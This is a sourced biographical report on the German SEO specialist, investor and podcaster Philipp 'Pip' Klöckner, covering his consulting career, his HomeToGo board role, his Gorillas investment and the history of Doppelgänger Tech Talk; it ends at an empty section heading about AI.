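# Philipp "Pip" Klöckner: Career, Investing, Podcasting and the Turn to AI

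## How did Klöckner build a career in search marketing?

Philipp "Pip" Klöckner, who also spells his surname Kloeckner, is a German search-marketing specialist, company adviser and angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies in exchange for a share). People in the German technology business know him mainly as co-host of the podcast Doppelgänger Tech Talk, which reaches more than 50,000 people twice a week, according to the hosts' own description of the show, Glöckler and Klöckner's *Doppelgänger*. They also know him from conferences, where he now talks about artificial intelligence. The Hamburg media company OMR advertised his talk at its May 2026 festival as an AI "crash course" on its speaker page, *Philipp Klöckner*.

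Klöckner learned his trade in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing a website so that it ranks higher in unpaid search results. Most public information about those years comes from short biographies on company and conference websites. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, and several of Klöckner's share whole sentences, so the fact that they agree is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The most complete biography with dates comes from HomeToGo, a listed holiday-rental company where he sits on the supervisory board.

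### From Greifswald to idealo

According to HomeToGo, Klöckner was born in 1980 in Greifswald, a town on the Baltic coast, and later earned a Diplom-Kaufmann degree at the local Ernst-Moritz-Arndt University. HomeToGo's English text gives the subject as "Economics", but *Top Rated Speakers*, from the speaker directory Eventible, lists it as business administration (Betriebswirtschaftslehre), the usual subject of a Diplom-Kaufmann.

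In 2005 he moved to Berlin and joined idealo, a price comparison site that had started five years earlier. He stayed until 2011. Sources disagree about his job there. HomeToGo lists him as "division manager" for travel, SEO and business intelligence (the analysis of a company's own data). Eventible and *Philipp Kloeckner*, an entry in the investor database PipeSeed, both list him as product manager and in-house SEO. PipeSeed gives six years in those roles, and Eventible also describes him as "heading Marketing". Two speaker biographies, *Philipp 'Pip' Klöckner*, written for an event in November 2022, and Project A's undated *Philipp Klöckner*, add the title of chief marketing officer (CMO). By 2026 the conference page DIGITAL X's *Doppelgänger Podcast* listed only "former CMO of Idealo" for his time there.

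These versions can all be partly true. Klöckner could have held several jobs in six years, and the longer biographies list three, apparently in rising order. Someone who headed marketing might also fairly translate the post as CMO. But HomeToGo used the more junior title when describing him, one of its own overseers, to shareholders. Only speaker biographies and interview introductions support the CMO title.

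He also traded web addresses on the side. The show notes to OMR Podcast's *Digital-Experte Philipp "Pip" Klöckner über Gorillas, Frank Thelen und Atomkraft* list a segment on his time as a "Domainer". He was still buying domains after he left idealo. In a 2012 tweet, which an interviewer for the marketing conference OMKB read back to him in 2021, he complained of being on yet another domain-buying spree.

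### How a price comparison site earns money

A price comparison site lists many shops' prices for one product, and visitors use it for free. idealo's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer Kotlin Java AWS Monetarisierung* describes the core of the business as merchants paying for qualified referrals, or "clickouts", to their shops. Each clickout brings in little, so the site needs many visitors and has to get them cheaply. Unpaid search results are the obvious source, since people who want to buy something often begin by typing its name into Google.

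In an example with invented numbers, people search Google for washing machines 100,000 times a month. A comparison site near the top of the results draws 20% of these searches, or 20,000 visits. Of those visitors, 60% click through to a shop. At 30 cents for each of the 12,000 clickouts, the shops owe the site €3,600, or 18 cents per visit.

If the site slips to the second page of results, where only 1% of searchers find it, visits fall to 1,000, clickouts to 600 and revenue to €180, while staff and server costs stay the same. The site could replace the missing 19,000 visits by buying Google ads, but at 25 cents a click they would cost €4,750 and earn €3,420. A business like this can therefore lose nearly all its income from one product group without changing anything on its own pages, and advertising is a profitable remedy only if a visit earns more than the ad click costs. Young sites have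 almost no protection against this, whereas famous ones have some because people go to them directly.

How a search engine operates determines the work needed to keep a site near the top of its results. *Self-Preferencing in Online Search under Article 6(5) DMA*, by the competition lawyer Thomas Höppner (2024), describes how the engine automatically crawls and indexes websites, stores the information for a time, presents it in some order of preference and sends the user to the site. A page can fail at any of these steps. For example, its quality makes no difference if the crawler (the program that fetches pages) never reaches it.

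For a shop with fifty products this is a small problem, because someone can write and check each page by hand. A site with a million products has to generate its pages from templates, and its filters for brand, colour, size and price can produce a huge number of addresses with nearly the same content. The crawler may then fetch duplicates and miss the pages that earn money. So the SEO specialist decides which pages the search engine should index, links them so that the crawler finds them, and designs templates whose headings match what people search for. Changing a template can improve every page built on it or damage them all overnight.

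Klöckner could therefore apply his skill in several industries. Eventible describes his speciality as the accessibility, "crawlability" and on-page optimisation of websites with extensive inventory, and names comparison search, marketplaces, classified advertising and travel. These businesses earn money in different ways. A marketplace may take a commission, for example, while a classifieds site may charge for the listing. But the first half of the washing-machine example, from search to visit, is the same for all of them, although the details vary. A classified advertisement disappears once the item sells, which leaves an empty page to deal with, and a travel site needs pages for thousands of places, many with only a handful of offers.

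### Rocket Internet and the consulting years

Klöckner became an independent consultant in 2011, according to Eventible. His best-known client was Rocket Internet, the Samwer brothers' Berlin company, which launched similar online shops and marketplaces in many countries. Rocket therefore had good reason to hire someone who could solve a search problem once and reuse the solution. Companies in the Rocket group employed more than 10,000 people, and one of them, Home24, sold more than 30,000 pieces of furniture and design, according to Home24's advertisement for a search-marketing intern, *Praktikant (w/m) im Bereich Search Engine Marketing (SEM)* (2013).

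HomeToGo lists Rocket Internet among Klöckner's clients, along with the group's companies Home24, the food-ordering services Foodpanda and Hellofood, the property site Lamudi and the Asian marketplace Lazada. Outside the group, it lists iPrice, a shopping comparison site in South-East Asia, and Mädchenflohmarkt, a German marketplace for second-hand fashion. According to Eventible, he also advised ventures in Russia, Poland, the Middle East, Latin America and India, and his work covered Google, Bing and the Russian search engine Yandex.

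It is harder to tell how large a part he played at Rocket, because sources describe his role differently. In the written introduction to a 2022 interview, OMKB called him an "External Search Strategy Consultant" to the company. A few paragraphs later, the moderator, Mario Rose, told the audience that Klöckner had built numerous international marketplaces and classifieds sites for Rocket. Project A makes a claim between these two, that he "helped shape" them. The consultant title is the most specific of the three descriptions and would be the easiest for a client to check.

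His longer engagements overlapped. *Philipp Kloeckner*, an online copy of what appears to be his own career profile, is the source for two of them.

| Years | Company | Business | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | Visual Meta | Shopping search | Search and product adviser | *Philipp Kloeckner* |
| 2012–2014 | Wimdu | Holiday apartments | Search strategy consultant | HomeToGo |
| 2015 | Treatwell, formerly Wahanda | Beauty appointments | Search strategy adviser | HomeToGo |
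| 2015–2018 | GetYourGuide | Tours and activities | Search strategy adviser | *Philipp Kloeckner* |
| 2016–2018 | Trade Machines | Industrial machinery | Managing director | HomeToGo |

The GetYourGuide entry describes his client work in the most detail. The company offered more than 25,000 activities, and the profile lists his tasks as SEO set-up, content structure, technical and on-page optimisation, expansion into other languages and countries, and the metrics for tracking progress. Most of this is design work. An adviser can settle the structure in a limited number of meetings and leave the company's own developers to build it, which is how one person could serve several clients at once.

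Trade Machines was different because he ran the company. HomeToGo lists him as managing director of Trade Machines FI GmbH from 2016 to 2018. The profile gives the company's aim as building the world's biggest platform for machinery and industrial equipment, and his duties as search marketing, business intelligence, product innovation and being a "Jack of all Trades". The site again had a large and varied inventory, this time of expensive items that few people search for. Neither text gives revenue or visitor numbers, so the post is evidence that he had management experience, but not of the results he achieved.

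Klöckner's first talk at OMKB was about watching competitors, and in the 2021 interview he still counted this among a marketer's standard tools. He said marketers need software that shows what their rivals are doing right, and he could not imagine doing SEO without at least an entry-level tool.

He also described how he had just used YouTube to get into Google's results quickly. He wanted a page about the audio app Clubhouse to rank, but his podcast's website was too new for Google to place it quickly, so he recorded a video on the subject and posted it on YouTube. By his account, the video appeared in Google's results five minutes later. This worked because YouTube already ranked well and, as he had noticed, nobody had yet posted a German video on the topic. He called the move tactical and opportunistic and did not expect it to matter in the long run.

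### Visual Meta and the case against Google

Visual Meta ran Ladenzeile and ShopAlike, search sites that gathered fashion and furnishings offers from many shops. Klöckner's profile dates his work for the company from 2010, before he left idealo, and also lists "Advising in the EU competition case against Google Inc." The European Commission found in that case in 2017 that Google had used its dominance in general search to favour its own price comparison service in the results, and fined it €2.4 billion, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Schlussanträge der Generalanwältin in der Rechtssache C-48/22 P* (2024).

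Visual Meta's part in the case is well documented. Höppner, its lawyer, writes that he had represented the company since 2012, first as a complainant and then as an intervener in Google's appeal. He is hardly neutral, and his 2024 book grew out of an expert opinion for idealo, but he would have known who his client was. His foreword does not mention Klöckner. HomeToGo lists Visual Meta among Klöckner's clients but does not mention the case. The account of Klöckner's personal role therefore rests on his own profile, which does not describe the advice he gave. A search specialist could have helped explain how a change in Google's results page moves traffic from one site to another, which a complaint of this kind has to do, but it is unknown whether Klöckner did that work, or how much of it.

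The dispute was about the weakness in the washing-machine example. Höppner's *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* (2020) dates the start of the infringement to January 2008, so its first years fell within Klöckner's time at idealo. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v Idealo*, from 2013 Google showed its own comparison results in blocks with pictures and prices at the top of the page. A rival could do everything right and still appear below them. A German court later awarded idealo about €465 million in damages, including interest, although idealo had claimed more than €3.3 billion. Wolters Kluwer attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of calculating such losses.

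Foundem, a British comparison site that complained to the Commission in 2009, stopped trading in December 2016 and blames Google's conduct, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Infederation Ltd v Google Inc and Others* (2026), a procedural judgment in the damages claim. The judgment also records that the EU courts dismissed Google's appeals against the 2017 decision in all but a minor respect.

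Klöckner made a similar argument about the podcast market in the 2021 OMKB interview. He said anyone who searched Google for the name of his podcast would probably find Google's own podcast product in first or second place, well above the show's website, Spotify or Apple. He thought many listeners used that product because it appeared at the top, without ever having chosen it over the others.

### "Over 100 startups"

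According to the 2022 event biography, Klöckner has "actively contributed to over 100 startups and growth companies", and a good dozen of them became unicorns, private companies valued at a billion dollars or more. OMKB had already published the claim in 2021, with the work spread over the previous 15 years. The 2026 DIGITAL X biography extends the period to 20 years but still gives more than 100 companies and a dozen unicorns. Both versions can be true, since "more than 100" has no upper limit, but it looks as if nobody has updated the count.

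The total is plausible. A hundred companies in 15 years is about seven a year, and a consultant's "contributing" can range from a one-off website audit to a role of several years like the one at Visual Meta. His profile also lists mentoring since 2015 at an accelerator, where a mentor can meet many startups quickly because the programme coaches groups of very young companies for a few months at a time. Apart from idealo and Rocket Internet, HomeToGo's biography names only twelve businesses that he advised or ran, though it presents the list as a selection.

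Klöckner's contribution to the unicorns is harder to assess, because the biographies that count them do not name them. Introducing him in 2022, Rose joked that with a dozen unicorns to his name, Klöckner could not have been entirely unsuccessful. But a company's valuation depends on its product, funding and timing as well as its search traffic, and successful companies can afford more consultants. None of the biographies reports what Klöckner changed at each company or what happened to its traffic afterwards, which we would need to know to credit him with a share of its success.

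## What has he done as an investor, adviser and board member?

From 2018 Klöckner sold his knowledge of search to a new kind of client, investors deciding whether to buy a company. He also put his own money into start-ups, and in 2021 he joined HomeToGo's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management but does not run the business. Biographies tend not to distinguish between these activities. OMKB, for example, introduced him in 2021 simply as an angel investor and adviser.

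An angel investor can lose the entire investment, while an adviser is paid whether or not the client's deal works out and normally agrees to keep the work confidential. A supervisory board member has legal duties to the company, and a listed company has to publish the member's pay and share dealings. Outsiders can therefore check a good deal about Klöckner's work on HomeToGo's supervisory board, but very little about his advice.

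### Advising private equity firms

According to HomeToGo's biography of him, Klöckner has advised the American firm KKR and "other top-tier private equity firms" on marketing and due diligence since 2018. Private equity firms buy companies or large stakes in them with investors' money and aim to sell at a profit. The biography doesn't name any deals or the other firms. This is normal, since a bidder has no reason to tell rivals what its advisers found, but it means we can't tell from the biography how many deals he worked on or whether his advice changed any of them.

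Buyers of a company use technical due diligence to examine its software and commercial due diligence to examine its market, customers and marketing. At the 2021 OMKB conference, Schahab Hosseiny, who runs the marketing agency Think11, asked Klöckner which tools he used for technical due diligence. According to OMKB's summary, Klöckner said he tended to work on the commercial side, especially on digital marketing and the digital product. He said he regularly used SimilarWeb, SimilarTech and BuiltWith, along with the search tools Ryte, SEMrush, Sistrix and Searchmetrics, and picked the best tool for each task.

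SimilarWeb estimates how many people visit a website and how they get there, for example through a search engine, through an advertisement or by typing in the address. SimilarTech and BuiltWith identify the software behind a site, such as its shop system or advertising trackers, largely from the code that its pages send to the browser. Sistrix and SEMrush track a site's Google rankings for many search terms. An adviser can use all of these tools without the target's help, and can measure its competitors the same way. The traffic figures are only estimates, though, and are least reliable for small sites. They are useful for finding questions to put to the seller, who can answer them with the company's own data.

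The answers can change the price a lot. In an invented example, a travel site earns €10 million a year and a bidder is considering paying twelve times that, or €120 million. The seller credits the site's success to its brand, but SimilarWeb estimates that half of its 40 million yearly visits come from unpaid search. If a change at Google took away 30% of those search visits, replacing the 6 million lost visits with advertising at 25 cents per click would cost €1.5 million a year. Profit would fall to €8.5 million. At the same multiple, the company would be worth €18 million less, so the bidder might still want it, but only at a lower price.

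In the 2021 interview, Klöckner discussed SEMrush, which had gone public the day before. He thought it had already reached much of its market, so its growth depended on how quickly the number of people working in online marketing increased. Most customers also stayed on the cheapest package for a long time, so revenue per customer grew less than at other software companies. He also discussed Hopin, a virtual events platform that had grown very fast during the pandemic. He wanted to separate the growth due to the lockdowns from what would remain afterwards, and said this was harder than ordinary share analysis. He expected more people to attend events online in the long run, but also expected Zoom to enter the same business, because video calls alone might not justify its valuation.

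He made these comments on stage about companies in the news, without access to their internal figures. But they concern the questions a commercial due diligence report has to answer: how large the market is, whether existing customers will spend more, and who else is likely to enter.

### Angel investments and mentoring

Klöckner's entry in the investor database Signal, *Philipp Kloeckner*, gives a range of $25,000 to $50,000 for his angel investments, with a "sweet spot" of $38,000, which is the midpoint rounded up. The entry is not a company filing, so the range is a better guide to what founders could ask him for than to what he paid. It also doesn't give the percentage he owns of each start-up. Depending on the valuation, $25,000 could buy 1% of one start-up or 0.1% of another.

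Signal lists him as a mentor at the accelerator Axel Springer Plug and Play since 2015, and as an angel investor there too. HomeToGo names two programmes, APX, which the publisher Axel Springer ran with the carmaker Porsche, and Plug and Play's accelerator in Hamburg. He may have worked with all three, or one of the biographies may have mixed up the names. Mentoring suits an angel investor because mentors get to know founders before most other investors have heard of them. But neither source names a start-up he backed through an accelerator, and mentors do not automatically own shares in the companies they coach.

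In the 2021 interview, Klöckner said he found the idea of an audio-only social network attractive, but called Clubhouse a hot potato he was not sure he wanted to touch. The app had started recommending irrelevant conversations and sending too many notifications, and he thought it was harder to win back a disappointed user than to get someone new to try a product.

He was also sceptical about cryptocurrencies, because after more than ten years they had not found a mass-market use. He still put a small part of what he called his modest wealth into them, which he described as insurance against being badly wrong.

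### Gorillas

Gorillas is his best-documented start-up investment. The Berlin company delivered groceries by bicycle within minutes from small warehouses in the city. It was already a unicorn when Klöckner discussed it at the 2021 OMKB conference. According to OMKB's summary, he described what a nearly perfect grocery service would look like and explained how discount supermarkets operate, what margins they earn, and how an investor might make money in the business.

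Those margins are the main difficulty. A supermarket customer picks goods off the shelf and carries them home, while a delivery company has to pay people to do both, out of a similar margin and a small delivery fee. Supporters argued that this would improve with size, because riders spend less time waiting and travelling when more customers live near each warehouse, and a larger buyer can negotiate better prices from suppliers. Sceptics doubted that enough people would keep ordering once the discounts stopped.

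In 2022 Klöckner still thought his investment in Gorillas would pay off. The show notes for his appearance on the OMR Podcast that year list a segment of about nine minutes on why, but do not give his reasons. As a shareholder, he had an interest in the answer. The episode also covered whether he would keep investing as an angel during a recession and the state of the venture capital market, a pressing matter for Gorillas because it needed outside funding for as long as its deliveries lost money.

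Getir, a Turkish competitor, bought Gorillas in December 2022. In April 2024 Getir announced that it would leave Gorillas' home market of Germany, as well as Britain and the Netherlands, to concentrate on Turkey.

The sale does not reveal whether Klöckner made or lost money, because an early investor's result depends on the terms of the original investment and later funding rounds as well as on the sale price. Suppose an angel investor pays €25,000 for 0.5% of a start-up. Later investors then put in €300 million for half of the company, with the right to get their money back first, which reduces the angel's share to 0.25%. If a buyer pays €350 million, a simple 0.25% share would be worth €875,000. But the later investors take their €300 million, and the angel receives only 0.5% of the remaining €50 million, or €250,000. At a price of €300 million or less, the angel gets nothing. If the buyer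 pays in its own shares, the result also depends on what those shares are worth when the angel can sell them.

### HomeToGo's supervisory board

HomeToGo runs a search site and marketplace for holiday rentals, with millions of offers from thousands of partners. It has much in common with the comparison and travel sites Klöckner had worked for earlier. Its co-founder and chief executive, Patrick Andrae, had worked for Rocket Internet and Home24, two of Klöckner's consulting clients.

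HomeToGo went public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money and then looks for a business to merge with. According to HomeToGo's *Remuneration Report for the Financial Year 2023* (2024), the merger took effect on 21 September 2021, when the owners of the operating company exchanged their shares for new shares in the listed one. The report gives Klöckner's pay from the following day.

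| Period | Klöckner's pay |
|---|---|
| 22 September to 31 December 2021 | €16,438.36 |
| 2022 | €60,000 |
| 2023 | €60,000 |

This is the standard rate for a member without additional roles. Members of the audit committee, to which Klöckner did not belong, receive €75,000 and its chair €90,000. The chair of the whole board is entitled to €120,000, but Christoph Schuh, who holds the post, declined payment for 2023. Supervisory board members receive no bonus or share options, so their fees do not depend on the share price.

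Klöckner has put some of his own money into HomeToGo shares. Board members of listed companies have to disclose such trades, and so do people and companies closely associated with them. HomeToGo's *Notification and public disclosure of transactions by persons discharging managerial responsibilities* (2022) covers a purchase he made himself on the Stuttgart exchange, for more than a year's fee. In HomeToGo's notifications of February and December 2025, the buyer is HiddenMarkets UG, a small limited company "closely associated" with him.

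| Date | Buyer | Shares | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | Klöckner | 20,000 | €4.22 | €84,400 |
| 13 February 2025 | HiddenMarkets UG | 33,191 | €1.60 | about €53,100 |
| 1 December 2025 | HiddenMarkets UG | 25,453 | €1.45 | about €36,900 |

The February 2025 purchase was part of a capital increase, in which a company sells new shares to raise money, so the €53,100 went to HomeToGo itself. The money for the other two purchases went to sellers on the exchange. The three notices do not establish his total shareholding, but they show that he, or a company close to him, kept buying after the price had fallen by well over half.

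Opinions differ on whether HomeToGo's board has done its job well. In 2023, the company's revenue rose 10% to €162 million. Its adjusted operating result, which excludes interest, taxes, depreciation and certain other items, improved from a loss of €20.7 million to a profit of €1.8 million, but shareholders saw little benefit. The German shareholder association SdK (2025) still supported the supervisory board before the May 2025 annual meeting. It noted that the board had met four times in 2024 with full attendance, and saw no reason to oppose another term for Klöckner.

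A year later the association changed its mind. In its voting plan for June 2026, SdK (2026) opposed discharge, the shareholders' formal approval of conduct during the year, for every board member. It cited a fall of about 90% in the share price since the listing and another large annual loss, caused mainly by a write-down on a company HomeToGo acquired in 2025. It also accused the supervisory board of granting excessive variable pay to Andrae and his co-founder Wolfgang Heigl.

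SdK judged the board as a whole and did not criticise Klöckner separately. Its complaint about pay concerns the supervisory board most directly, because the board decides on these awards. In 2022 it granted Andrae long-term incentives with a target value of €970,000 for each of four years, on top of a fixed salary of about €250,000. The awards lose value when the share price falls, and by the end of 2023 none of the executives had cashed in any of that grant. SdK, however, objected to the payments reported for 2025. Shareholders nevertheless discharged all members of both boards on 16 June 2026 and approved every item by a large majority, according to HomeToGo (2026), with 58.8% of the voting capital represented.

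The term proposed for Klöckner in May 2025 runs until the meeting that approves the 2028 accounts, normally held in 2029. He was evidently elected, since HomeToGo was still disclosing trades on his account in December 2025. The June 2026 agenda included no supervisory board elections, and the only departure the company announced that day was from the management board. Unless he has resigned since, Klöckner is still on the supervisory board in December 2026.

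## How did Doppelgänger Tech Talk start and grow?

By the time Klöckner joined HomeToGo's supervisory board in September 2021, he had been hosting a podcast with the internet entrepreneur Philipp Glöckler for about a year. According to *Philipp Gloeckler*, a speaker biography for a live recording of the show in November 2022, Glöckler co-founded Avocadostore, an online marketplace for sustainable products, in 2009, and the podcast marketplace Lollipod in 2022. OMR's *How two digital nerds from the Fatherland jumpstarted the Clubhouse hype* (2021) explains that the two men called the podcast Doppelgänger because people often mixed them up due to their similar names.

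The first episode, "Ground Rules", probably appeared in the summer of 2020. The fiftieth, Glöckler and Klöckner's *#050 Apple WWDC & iCar* (2021), came out on 12 June 2021. OMR still described the show as weekly in January 2021, and counting back 49 weeks from the fiftieth episode gives 4 July 2020. The first episode's title also mentions the payments company Wirecard, which had filed for insolvency nine days before that date. If the hosts switched to two episodes a week before June 2021, they started somewhat later in 2020.

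They have released two episodes a week ever since. Episode 558 appeared on 2 May 2026, which makes 508 episodes in just under five years.

### Two hosts and no guests

In the show's description, Glöckler and Klöckner promise to analyse the business models and strategies of the most important technology companies and their effect on society. Their subjects include the big American platforms, competition law, shares, investing and digital marketing. During results season they go through companies one by one. On 2 May 2026, for example, they spent about 13 minutes on Google, 11 on Meta and less than three on Apple.

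In quieter weeks the hosts have time for odder material. The podcast's page on the statistics site My Podcast Data reproduces the notes to ten episodes from 2023 and 2024. In one, Klöckner spent more than 48 minutes on a presentation that FC Barcelona's media business hoped would attract stock-market investors. Another episode devoted 24 minutes to an aspiring freelance consultant's questions about how to find clients and what to charge. The hosts have also explained how venture capital and private equity funds work, and used the accounts of the browser company Opera to discuss the US antitrust case against Google.

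Judging by the notes, Klöckner does much of the explaining. In the fiftieth episode, he explained why software companies that charge by use rather than by fixed subscription are interesting to investors, and why a failure at the network company Fastly had taken down large parts of the internet that week.

He told OMKB in 2022 that they had done nearly everything wrong. He said podcasts grow mainly by having guests and keeping episodes under 45 minutes, and Doppelgänger had never done either. Its longest episode had run for more than two hours. He didn't regret this, because they had wanted to make their own show rather than follow a formula. Episodes have stayed long since then. Of the 14 from 2021 to 2026 whose notes this report cites, the shortest lasts 66 minutes.

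Klöckner and Glöckler also worked without a script or a clear editorial line, as Klöckner had told OMKB a year earlier, and he admitted that this sometimes made him stammer. Listeners regularly asked for video or live events. Klöckner replied in 2022 that companies grow by concentrating on a few right things, and that he and Glöckler preferred to ask which new idea they would choose if they could pursue only one a year.

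### Clubhouse

The podcast was about six months old when its hosts became briefly famous through Clubhouse, an American app. Users could enter live audio "rooms", listen to a conversation and ask to join in. The app ran only on Apple devices, and newcomers needed an invitation from a member. Each new member received just two invitations.

Glöckler got in shortly before New Year 2021. After their next episode, the hosts held a discussion on the app, and about 12 people came. Glöckler challenged Klöckner to at least double that next time. According to OMR, Klöckner's solution was a Telegram group where everyone the hosts had invited was asked to pass their own invitations to other Doppelgänger listeners.

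This could work so well because each new member could invite two more people. If everyone uses both invitations, a chain started by one member brings in 2,046 people after ten rounds, compared with ten people if everyone uses only one. The group therefore had to leave as few invitations unused as possible, and Klöckner tweeted that he wanted to switch off the "internal damping factor". Members could also sometimes admit phone contacts who were already on the waiting list without using an invitation.

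The invitation chain soon spread beyond the podcast's audience. It reached OMR's editor-in-chief, Roland Eisenbrand, who invited the company's founder, Philipp Westermeyer. Then Ann-Katrin Schmitz, a social media consultant with 118,000 Instagram followers, posted about Clubhouse, and Klöckner said her posts multiplied the Telegram group's membership. Sellers began offering invitations on eBay. Klöckner split the group by federal state to cope with the demand. He also wrote a guide to getting an invitation, supported by a YouTube video, which reached the top of Google's results within 48 hours. By Saturday, 16 January, the group had about 2,000 members. The app ranked 65th in the German App Store that night and first by Tuesday.

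The hosts seem to have started Clubhouse's rise in Germany, but it needed people like Schmitz, with far larger followings than the podcast had, to make it big. Two thousand people in a chat group can't put an app at the top of a national chart by themselves, and Clubhouse had already taken off in the United States with the help of celebrities and well-known investors. Much of OMR's account comes from what Klöckner and Glöckler said in Clubhouse rooms, but the order of events supports them, since OMR's own staff had been on the waiting list for months before they got in through the chain.

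Klöckner told OMKB that spring that he saw Clubhouse as a good place to find new listeners for the podcast, because both products were audio. Until then the audience had come mostly from marketing and technology. The press attention added journalists, whom he thought the show would otherwise have reached later or not at all.

He spent 24 to 30 hours on Clubhouse in his first week and, as an Android user, bought an iPhone for it. About two months later, he was down to a regular session on Wednesday evenings. He found the recommendations poor and the notifications excessive, and he mostly listened anyway, for which a podcast was almost as good. The app had also depended on people's fear of missing something, and he felt little pull to use it once he accepted that he would always miss things. Clubhouse's founders never contacted him. The company dropped the invitation system in July 2021 and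 announced in April 2023 that it was cutting half its staff.

### The audience

The only detailed listener figures come from Klöckner's 2022 interview with OMKB. He said the podcast had begun that year with about 25,000 listeners per episode, and the hosts wanted to double this by the end of the year. By his comparison, the audience would at first have filled Rostock's Ostseestadion, would now fill Kaiserslautern's Fritz-Walter-Stadion, and might fill Berlin's Olympiastadion, with 80,000 people, by December.

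Later figures come from Glöckler and Klöckner's description of the show, which podcast directories copy. One directory, Rephonic, also recorded the show's chart positions around the end of 2025.

| Date | Listeners | Place among German business podcasts on Apple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | About 25,000 per episode | – | OMKB |
| Spring 2022 | Just under 40,000 for the best episode | – | OMKB |
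| 28 July 2025 | "More than 50,000" | 9 | *Doppelgänger Tech Talk* |
| End of 2025 | "More than 50,000" | 9 | Rephonic on Glöckler and Klöckner |
| May 2026 | "More than 50,000" | – | Glöckler and Klöckner |

The hosts evidently reached their target of 50,000, though the description gives no date or counting method. Its wording stayed the same from July 2025 to May 2026, so it can't show whether the audience grew during that time. The chart places, which are independent of the hosts, suggest that the show held its position against other podcasts, but they would stay the same if every podcast gained or lost listeners together.

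About 90% of listeners in 2022 were men and only 8% were women, which he called disappointing for a show that wanted to spread knowledge. He said that if the show filled the Olympiastadion, more than 10,000 of the people there should be women. Even 10,000 would be only 12.5% of a crowd of 80,000, but the 2022 share would have meant 6,400. He attributed the imbalance partly to the show's subjects and partly to both hosts being men. He ruled out inviting female guests to change this because he thought the show had to stay authentic. No later figure shows whether the share has changed.

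### Discord and the €500 hoodie

Klöckner said that a podcast only communicates in one direction, so the hosts looked for a way to hear back from listeners. They tried Clubhouse and then Telegram, which he did not want to use for long because of its "geopolitical implications". They then moved to Signal, where they immediately hit the limit of 1,000 people per group. The large group also drained members' phone batteries, because Signal encrypts each message separately for each recipient. Klöckner greatly overstated this work as two to the power of a thousand operations per message, when it grows roughly in line with the number of members. Slack would have worked but reminded people of the office, so the hosts settled on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers.

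By spring 2022 the Discord server had 5,000 members, about 300 of whom were online at almost any time. Both hosts were there daily and usually answered within 24 hours. Members also helped one another and sometimes the show. According to the notes to the fiftieth episode, the community provided a spreadsheet of 136 apps that Apple had displayed at its developer conference. Klöckner thought the discussions on the server were the best he had anywhere, with more depth and respect than on Twitter.

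After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the hosts asked their listeners to donate to Mission Lifeline, an organisation that normally rescues refugees in the Mediterranean and was now bringing people out of Ukraine. Listeners had long wanted Doppelgänger merchandise, which the hosts had always refused to sell, but now the hosts promised a limited-edition hoodie to everyone who gave more than €500. Klöckner told OMKB that the campaign raised over €650,000.

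This is a large sum for a show of that size. It comes to more than €16 for each of the 40,000 listeners to its best episode, and most listeners presumably gave nothing. Klöckner said many people had donated out of conviction, but that the artificial scarcity had helped. He also took the donations as a sign that the Doppelgänger brand had become stronger than his own name.

### Klöckner as a critic

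Klöckner told OMKB in 2022 that his tweets always carried a good deal of sarcasm, criticism and scepticism, and that he was partly to blame for the provocative replies. In 2021, he said he gets caught up in debates and is then annoyed that he started writing.

His best-known opponent is the investor Frank Thelen, whom many Germans know from *Die Höhle der Löwen*, a television show where founders pitch to investors. In 2022 the OMR Podcast listed Klöckner's "feud" with Thelen as a topic and put Thelen's name in the episode title. The segment lasted 18 minutes, twice as long as the one on Gorillas. The show notes don't include what the two men accused each other of, and only Klöckner was on the episode to give his side.

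Their investment views differ. In September 2021 Thelen launched a fund called 10xDNA, which was to hold more than 30 stocks and invest in cryptocurrencies, quantum computing, 3D printing and biotech, according to *Frank Thelen launches his own equity fund* (Schulte, 2021). The case for such a fund is that a few technologies will change whole industries, and that investors who wait for proof will pay much more. Klöckner tends to ask for proof first. He has expressed doubts about cryptocurrencies, and in 2022 he called it risky for a company worth $600 billion to stake a lot on virtual reality, which had failed to break through even during the pandemic. Their positions would make a quarrel natural, though this is an inference rather than a documented account of the dispute.

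The company was Meta, and his comments on it are a better documented example of how he argues. When asked for Meta's Achilles heel, he called the whole company a "trainwreck" and said the real question was what strengths it had left. He argued that young people had been leaving Facebook since 2013, and that Meta made no phones, so Apple and Google could restrict how it tracked users. He added that Meta had no payment system, so it could not easily prove to advertisers that someone who saw an ad had gone on to buy the product. He expected conditions to get harder for Meta but did not predict its collapse.

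Meta's shares fell heavily during the rest of 2022, but the business recovered, and the notes to the episode of 2 May 2026 report strong growth in its results. His points about phones and payments were sound but limited, and Meta still went on to sell much more advertising.

Listeners generally seem to like the style. Around the end of 2025, the show averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars from about 8,200 ratings. Rephonic displayed only a few written reviews. One reviewer complained that the hosts now talked only about Elon Musk, and another praised their coverage of company results but thought they lived in a "left-green bubble".

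### Comment on companies in which the hosts have an interest

Glöckler and Klöckner discuss shares on the podcast, and they address the question of what they own themselves mainly through a disclaimer on their website. They have linked to it since at least June 2021, and in the show's description they urge people to read it before buying shares or other securities without their own analysis. The same description introduces Klöckner as an investor and adviser to start-ups, growth companies and private equity firms.

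Listeners therefore know what kinds of interest he may have, but the description names no holdings or clients. To find out whether he has an interest in a specific company, they depend on what he says in the episode or on other records. Such records exist for his HomeToGo shares, but mostly not for his start-ups or private equity work. If a company that a client wanted to buy came up on the show, he could avoid the subject but could hardly explain why.

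European Union market-abuse rules require anyone who publicly recommends a share to present the information objectively and disclose their own interests in it. Whether a conversation about a company's results counts as a recommendation depends on what the hosts say, and much of the show is analysis without advice to buy or sell.

Advertising is another possible conflict of interest. In 2021 the hosts did not yet accept product placements, and in 2022 Klöckner said they carried little advertising. By 2023 they had sponsors such as the computer maker Lenovo, and in 2024 the wealth manager LIQID used the show to promote a webinar on why professionals invest in venture capital. Such messages are marked as advertising in the notes. One from 2023 offered tickets to a conference held by the web-hosting company IONOS, where Klöckner was giving the keynote.

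The notes contain less detail about shares. In September 2023 Klöckner explained on the show why he had been wrong about Arlo Technologies, a maker of security cameras, but the notes don't show whether the mistake cost him money.

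## How did AI become central to his commentary from 2023?

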